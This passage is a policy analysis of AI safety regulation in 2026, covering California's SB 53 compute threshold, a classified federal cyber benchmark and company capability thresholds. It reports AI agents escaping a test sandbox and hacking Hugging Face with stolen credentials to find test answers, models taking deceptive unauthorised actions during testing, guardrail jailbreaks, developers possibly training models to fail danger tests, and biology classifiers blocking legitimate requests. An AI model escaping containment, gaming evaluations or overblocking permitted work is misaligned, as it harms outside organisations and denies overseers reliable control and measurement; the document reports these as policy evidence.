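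Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the line. But the safety framework SB 53 requires is for the developer's frontier models, according to the Assembly privacy committee's summary of existing law. Anthropic could apply its framework to a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

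McCandlish's statement is weaker evidence than a table of models and totals would be, because he gave no figures for individual models and didn't explain how he had counted. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model would be under the line by the first figure but over it by the total of 1.1 × 10^26, which SB 53 uses. "Most" is also less informative than it sounds, because developers release many small, cheap models that nobody would expect to reach 10^26. The important part of his claim is that some frontier models were below the line.

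Anthropic is campaigning for a lower federal threshold, and the statement helps its case, but a lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. The claim seems more likely to be true than not, but the state has no published totals to check it against. SB 1047 would have put some duties on compute providers, according to CSIS, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers.

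The disclosure also came too late for California's review. The Department of Technology said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish spoke.

### Why SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to the test. The Assembly committee's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026),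 a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over about four days.

McCandlish said California's own review had found that the 10^26 line alone kept incidents like this one out of the law's scope. Other sources attribute the gap to a different part of SB 53. KQED reports that developers need to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Assembly committee's paper similarly describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

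At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A threshold for reporting concerns the incident, not compute, and nobody had reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

On KQED's account, the attack would have been exempt from SB 53 even if every model involved had used 10^27 FLOP. If the models were below 10^26, SB 53 had two separate reasons not to apply, and lowering the threshold would remove only one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same attack was reportable in the European Union, but warns that future incidents may not be.

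McCandlish was referring to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review that California's Government Operations Agency produced in November 2026 with advice from four outside experts. Its proposals on incidents fit the harm-based explanation. According to Rob Wiblin of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

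The proposals don't make clear who would be covered. The three main recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's official announcement, include no replacement for the 10^26 figure, and neither does the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The announcement says that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, but Wiblin describes them as standards for every large frontier company. Standards for all companies would cover an efficient model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or a startup with no revenue, while the reach of the narrower version would depend on how the legislature defines "frontier".

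Much of the rest of the plan concerns independent checks. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on two recent laws, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Under the November report's proposals, the state would also license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them itself. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are currently under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Better auditors would help most with models already in scope, because they can't do much about a model that nobody is required to show them.

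The November report's recommendations are not law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but Wiblin notes that a law they pass in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. They could avoid the delay with a two-thirds majority, or shorten it by passing the law in a special session.

### Why the line ages

A delay of a year matters because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. If an ability needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

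C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Take an ability that requires exactly 10^26 FLOP when a legislature writes its law. The table shows what happens at three possible rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | Compute needed after 2 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

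Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls well below the American threshold after two years. At the other two rates, it falls below the European threshold as well.

The rate of 3 is the best documented. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain each year. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The paper measured how well models predict text, however, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability such as finding software flaws may fall at a different rate.

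The rates of 6 and 16 fall between the lowest and highest estimates that *The Closing Window* collects, 3 and 60. Both rates are better read as scenarios than as measurements with a known margin of error. Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Copying an ability from an existing model, for example by distillation, is often much cheaper for a company than being the first to produce it.

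The fastest rate in the table is about five times the slowest, and because the difference compounds, the resulting compute figures differ by a factor of 28 after two years. A regulator who plans around the slowest rate because it is the best documented could therefore underestimate compute by more than a factor of ten within two years, an error that resembles tail truncation.

The 10^26 figure was more than three years old when McCandlish made his disclosure. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have needed less than 4 × 10^24 by the end of 2026. A threshold meant to catch that ability would now have to be lower than even Europe's.

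SB 53's definition is supposed to track the frontier instead, but McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on how well it does that. If some frontier models are below 10^26, the most capable models are no longer always the ones with the largest training runs.

An annual review can keep up with the slowest rate reasonably well if the legislature acts on the review. At a sixteenfold yearly gain, a threshold that was right in January would be about four times too high by July.

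### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal line at 10^25 FLOP, the same as Europe's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued that transparency laws weren't enough. He discussed legislation in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The duties he proposes are much heavier than those in SB 53. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Models would also undergo independent tests, after which the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei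 presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 line would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that well-funded companies could absorb the expense more easily, so rules meant for the most advanced systems might protect those companies from competition. He put leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line.

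His concern about competition is reasonable. Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget, and the company proposing the rule is among those best able to pay them. The objection is stronger against Amodei's proposals than it would be against SB 53, because a 90-day wait could make a startup lose a funding round, while publishing a safety framework takes some staff time.

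A 10^25 FLOP line would exclude nearly all hobbyists and most university projects, but a well-funded startup could afford to cross it. At the same assumed $2 per chip-hour, a single training run of that size costs about $11 million, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments. That price will keep falling. Kumar and Manning's forecast for a threshold like Europe's suggests that a fixed 10^25 line would before long cover far more than a few leading laboratories.

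Sacks and McCandlish can't both be describing all frontier models. A model trained with under 10^26 FLOP used less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks attributes to the leaders, so its training compute would be less than ten times the proposed line, rather than a hundred times.

The two statements could both be true if they refer to different models. Some companies may have spent 10^27 FLOP on their largest training runs while Anthropic got comparable results with less. In that case, compute would vary more than tenfold among models of similar ability, and no single compute threshold could cleanly separate frontier models from the rest. Alternatively, the two men may have counted differently, since a total that includes synthetic data and every stage of later training is larger than one for the main run alone.

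One of them may also be wrong. Sacks doesn't work at the companies whose models he was describing, and EconoTimes gives no source for his figure. McCandlish has access to real figures but published none. His statement is the better evidence about Claude, but it doesn't cover models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

The government could resolve much of this by requiring developers to report each model's total compute under one counting method. California's November plan would have companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. Those reports would be useful, but a company's quarterly total isn't the same as the compute that went into a particular model.

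Adding SB 53's revenue test to a 10^25 line would answer much of Sacks's objection, because developers with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the heavier duties. That exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous model. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely small companies are to produce such models, and efficiency gains raise that likelihood every year.

A federal 10^25 line would probably affect California's definition, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition where doing so is consistent with the state law's purposes.

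### Thresholds on developers

Legislators could also base thresholds on developers instead of models. SB 53 already has a revenue test for developers, but it applies only after a model has passed the compute test. A threshold based only on the developer would cover a company because of its size or spending, and the company's duties could then extend to all of its models, however little compute each had used.

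Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach. According to Reason Foundation, it has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several indicators of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also lists training above 10^26 FLOP and has a separate capability requirement.

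This approach would handle the models McCandlish described, because Anthropic is a large company whether a given Claude model took 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The regulator wouldn't need to decide how much synthetic data to count, or how much of a parent model's compute should count toward a distilled model. Some duties also apply more naturally to a company than to a model. A company protects its whistleblowers and computer systems as a whole, so it would make little sense for those protections to depend on which model an employee was working on.

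A few invented cases show how the rules would differ. The last column assumes a test like Michigan's, with duties that extend to all of a covered developer's models.

| Case | SB 53 | 10^25 line alone | Developer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, highly capable model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, harmless research model, 10^23 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
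| Startup spending $40 million a year, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup spending $40 million a year, distilled model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second case is a false alarm, and a developer test would produce many of them. A large company may train hundreds of small models, and a retailer or a bank could exceed a spending threshold without making anything dangerous. A legislature could limit the burden by giving covered companies only company-wide duties at first, such as security and incident reporting, and requiring expensive tests only for models that a quick check had flagged.

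Gaps in coverage of small developers are harder to fix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found general developer-level thresholds mostly undesirable and preferred compute, ideally combined with other measures. A young company can train a powerful model before it has much revenue, which is presumably why the ballot measure also uses capital and valuation, though even those figures depend on what investors believe about the company. Headcount may become an even worse guide as AI systems do more of the research, because a small team could then do work that once took hundreds of people.

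Companies can also change their legal structure more easily than their models. A developer might move a project into a separate firm, or license a model from a partner below the revenue threshold. SB 53 guards against part of this by counting affiliates' revenue, but a state would struggle to examine the accounts of a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download.

Reason Foundation objects that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will have to work out whether each law covers them, and a mix of spending, revenue and compute tests would make that harder. A federal definition could solve this, although any mistake in it would apply in every state.

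Combining a developer test with a 10^25 line would cover the first three cases in the table but miss the startup with the distilled model. Someone would have to test that model to find out whether it could help carry out a serious attack, because neither its compute nor its developer's finances would reveal the danger.

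## The American government's classified cyber benchmark

The federal government now has a test for serious attacks, but it covers only hacking and only models that developers choose to submit. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which ordered officials to build the test.

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first let only a limited group of organisations use it, so that they could strengthen their defences. The order makes a similar sequence available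 for other models, with officials getting access first, then selected organisations, then everyone else.

The administration took months to agree on how strict to be. One draft would have made the review mandatory, and another gave the government 90 days. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to impede America's lead over China. The order he eventually signed makes the review voluntary and gives the government 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions.

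### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches its threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. As worded, "determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both.

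A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". This early-access release may come well before the public launch. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for the choice.

The order has no appeal procedure, and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A European provider can contest its model's classification, but on paper an American developer has less need to, because designation brings no compulsory duties and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. However, the government has other ways to stop a release, and it used one ten days later.

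### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive restricting two new Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra guardrails for public use. Any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, needed a licensed exemption to use either model, even inside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

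The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found one that it said gave Fable capabilities comparable to those of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

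The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. Anthropic also added a new classifier to filter out attempts to exploit software (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

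The classified benchmark played no known part in this. It wasn't due until August, and the dispute was more about Fable's guardrails than the underlying model's abilities. With its guardrails off, Fable 5 would presumably score about the same as Mythos 5 on a hacking test, yet Anthropic considered Fable 5 suitable for the public and Mythos 5 too dangerous. Deciding whether to release a model like Fable also requires testing how easily someone can defeat its guardrails, which the order doesn't mention.

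### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the models launched the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

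Nobody has reported a legal order behind the delay. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives.

### What officials decided in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It has not published the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

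Public knowledge of the framework comes from people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. Like "most advanced" in the European rules, "state-of-the-art" could exempt a dangerous model that lags behind the leading ones.

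The framework doesn't cover open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. He is right that a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese companies. But the exclusion also seems to apply to American open-weight models, which their developers could submit before release and can't recall afterwards.

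During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit access by the developer's own staff. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves dangers that arise before submission unexamined. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier proposals have overlooked companies' internal use of such models.

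Testing a model's hacking ability can itself be dangerous. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber-safety filters off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 independent failures. Because the filters were off, the actions also don't show that the American government was wrong to clear the models, but they support the framework's reported emphasis on secure test environments.

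### What has changed since August

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The administration has also added a second voluntary arrangement. Six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

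At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments may improve the companies' own monitoring, but nobody can learn from them where the NSA's threshold is.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

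A direct test of hacking avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds. If a startup used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to distill a model that could break into a well-defended network, the benchmark could identify that model, and it wouldn't flag a huge model that was useless at hacking. But the startup would have to submit its model. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the August briefing won't opt in because they know too little about the process.

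Keeping the tasks secret makes the test harder to train for. With a danger threshold, a developer may want a *low* score. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them without losing the ability to carry out other attacks. Published tasks can also end up in training data by accident, which raises scores without a gain in ability. Secrecy reduces both problems, but it may help less with each model a developer submits, because the agencies may share their assessments and the developer can learn from them.

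The price is that outsiders can't check the cut-off or how often the test gets a model wrong. They also can't tell what testers do with a rare success, and this alone can decide whether a model is covered. Take the simulated network attack described earlier, which GPT-5.5 completed twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times, with the same average of 22 steps. Here is how the two models would fare under three invented rules:

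| Rule for coverage | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 complete attack in 10 attempts | Covered | Covered |
| At least 5 complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not covered | Covered |
| An average of at least 24 steps | Not covered | Not covered |

All three rules sound reasonable. The first is the most cautious and makes sense if an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The third could miss a model that usually gets stuck but sometimes finishes.

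Chance also affects the result. A model with a true success rate of 30% and independent attempts would meet the first rule about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10) and the second about 15% of the time. An outsider who learned that the NSA had not designated this model wouldn't know whether the model was weak or unlucky, or the rule was strict.

Hiding the tasks provides most of the protection, but much of the downside of secrecy comes from also hiding the scoring rule and the results. The government could keep every task secret and still publish its scoring rule and the number of models it had tested and designated. A developer might then aim for a score just below the cut-off, which is a reason to keep the exact cut-off secret. In that case, outside experts with security clearance could check the error rate and report on it publicly.

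### The dispute over secret, voluntary rules

The administration has explained the voluntary design more clearly than the secrecy. In the order, Trump says advanced AI is both a strength and a security problem, and that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems. The framework is unpublished, and an official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

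Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook only tech companies have seen can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

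The events of June and July give the licensing charge some support. The government stopped one company's release, slowed another's, and then cleared both, and Lutnick used the word "approve". But both episodes predate the framework, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under separate powers. Without the document, or a case in which a developer refuses to take part, it is hard to judge whether the government now treats the review as a condition of release.

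Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk before the Mythos announcement, and the two sides were in court over the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Even if officials decide every case on technical grounds, they can't prove it to people who haven't seen the evidence.

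Several critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control.

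### Dangers outside cybersecurity

Even a perfectly accurate hacking test would be a poor guide to other dangers. A general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws may well be good at biology too, so a cyber benchmark would catch some biologically dangerous models by luck. But a specialised model that designs proteins would score zero, even if its designs were harmful. Trump's order has no equivalent of Biden's separate threshold for biological models.

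The August definition might go further than the order, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Developers can't be sure without a definition of that phrase or a published test. The September accord names biosecurity and chemical threats, but it leaves signatories to monitor their own models for these threats and hire their own auditors.

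## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several companies that signed the September accord already test whether their models could help someone with biological or chemical weapons, under policies the companies wrote themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in late 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests new models for them, and sets out the protections it will add once a model has one of those abilities.

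The companies revise these policies often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The second version of OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The policies are also voluntary. OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the European rules, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company can therefore loosen a threshold in its own policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

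### From a threat to a safeguard

A framework starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system and how. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with an ordinary science degree who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic turns this into a capability level, CB-1, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and use such a weapon, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

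Anthropic can't test a model by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so its testers use proxies. In 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, they measured how much the model helped people with the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. They also gave it virology problems, asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, and checked whether it could get around DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

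The companies then decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, checks on trusted users exempt from those classifiers, payments for jailbreak reports, and security controls against theft of the model's weights.

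The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI counts it as relevant to risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring the harm to be measurable is practical, because a threshold can't be applied without a test, but it also means that a severe danger nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold. OpenAI has separate "research categories" for risks that it understands less well.

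### What the thresholds say

The table gives one threshold from each company. The Google DeepMind wording comes from the version it published in September 2025.

| Company and level | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | A model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
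| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | A model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic explains its terms in the most detail. The scarce experts are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, and the weapons are those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The user is a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those it would have if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can't fall back below CB-2 when newer models overtake it, as it could under the European phrase "the most advanced models".

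OpenAI has a level above High, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, calls High vague and says the bar for Critical sounds extremely high. It also points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work, which a threshold based on automation might miss.

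Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In principle, someone could estimate this number, although the threshold doesn't specify one.

### Ruling out a capability

To rule out a capability, a company needs enough evidence that a model lacks it. This evidence is harder to get than evidence that the model has the capability, because one convincing success can prove an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's best performance. Many test results therefore don't settle whether the model has the capability, and what happens to the model then depends on who has the burden of proof.

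Suppose a company's experts put the chance that each of three models has a dangerous ability at 2%, 30% and 95%. If the company adds safeguards only when the ability is more likely than not, one model gets them. If it adds them unless the chance is below 5%, two models do. Under the illustrative assumption used earlier, that a miss is a thousand times as bad as scrutiny, the cutoff would be 0.1% and all three models would get safeguards. Anthropic gives no probability at which it considers a capability ruled out.

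Anthropic's policy used to require it to show that a model was safe enough for its standard protections. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model with those protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them.

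As models approach a capability threshold, it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is sensible because the risks are analysed even if a model is wrongly judged to be below the threshold.

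Precautionary safeguards can hinder legitimate users. The classifiers on Fable, the public version of Mythos, block most biology research tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that a large share of the earlier blocks were false alarms.

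### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One reason was a jump in scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

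On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it described as a precaution. Six months later, it was considering the next level, Critical, for a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. By 18 August, it was describing "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the threshold. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

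OpenAI went from its first High designation to its first Critical one in just under seven months. That interval doesn't measure how fast hacking ability grew, because a company applies a precautionary label when it can no longer rule out an ability, which may be well before a model actually has it. The abilities of OpenAI's models grew faster than the dates suggest if GPT-5.3-Codex was really below High, and more slowly if an earlier model had already reached High unnoticed.

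The choice between the High and Critical labels matters most before release. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The attack on Hugging Face in July took place during internal testing. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the attack came from a system that OpenAI hadn't placed at the level that requires safeguards during development.

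This supports the complaint that the Critical threshold was set too high, at least for the danger a model poses to outsiders while its developer is testing it. The same critical post argued that misuse of models offered through a company's servers is relatively low-stakes, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could withdraw the model. That argument offers little reassurance about an attack that began inside the company. In August, OpenAI responded by strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

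### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A few weeks earlier, it had come to the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, though with some uncertainty about CB-2.

The CB-1 finding changed little, because Anthropic was already using the protections for that level. At CB-2, it would extend them to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting those routes. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at CB-2 have security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

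Anthropic also concluded in its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, including a comparison with Opus 5.5. Participants used the model on a research problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
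| Participants who said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven times as fast. But CB-2 is about whether a model can replace rare experts, and a team can work quickly and still produce an unworkable plan. The low feasibility scores are therefore better evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 than the time savings are that it reaches it. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

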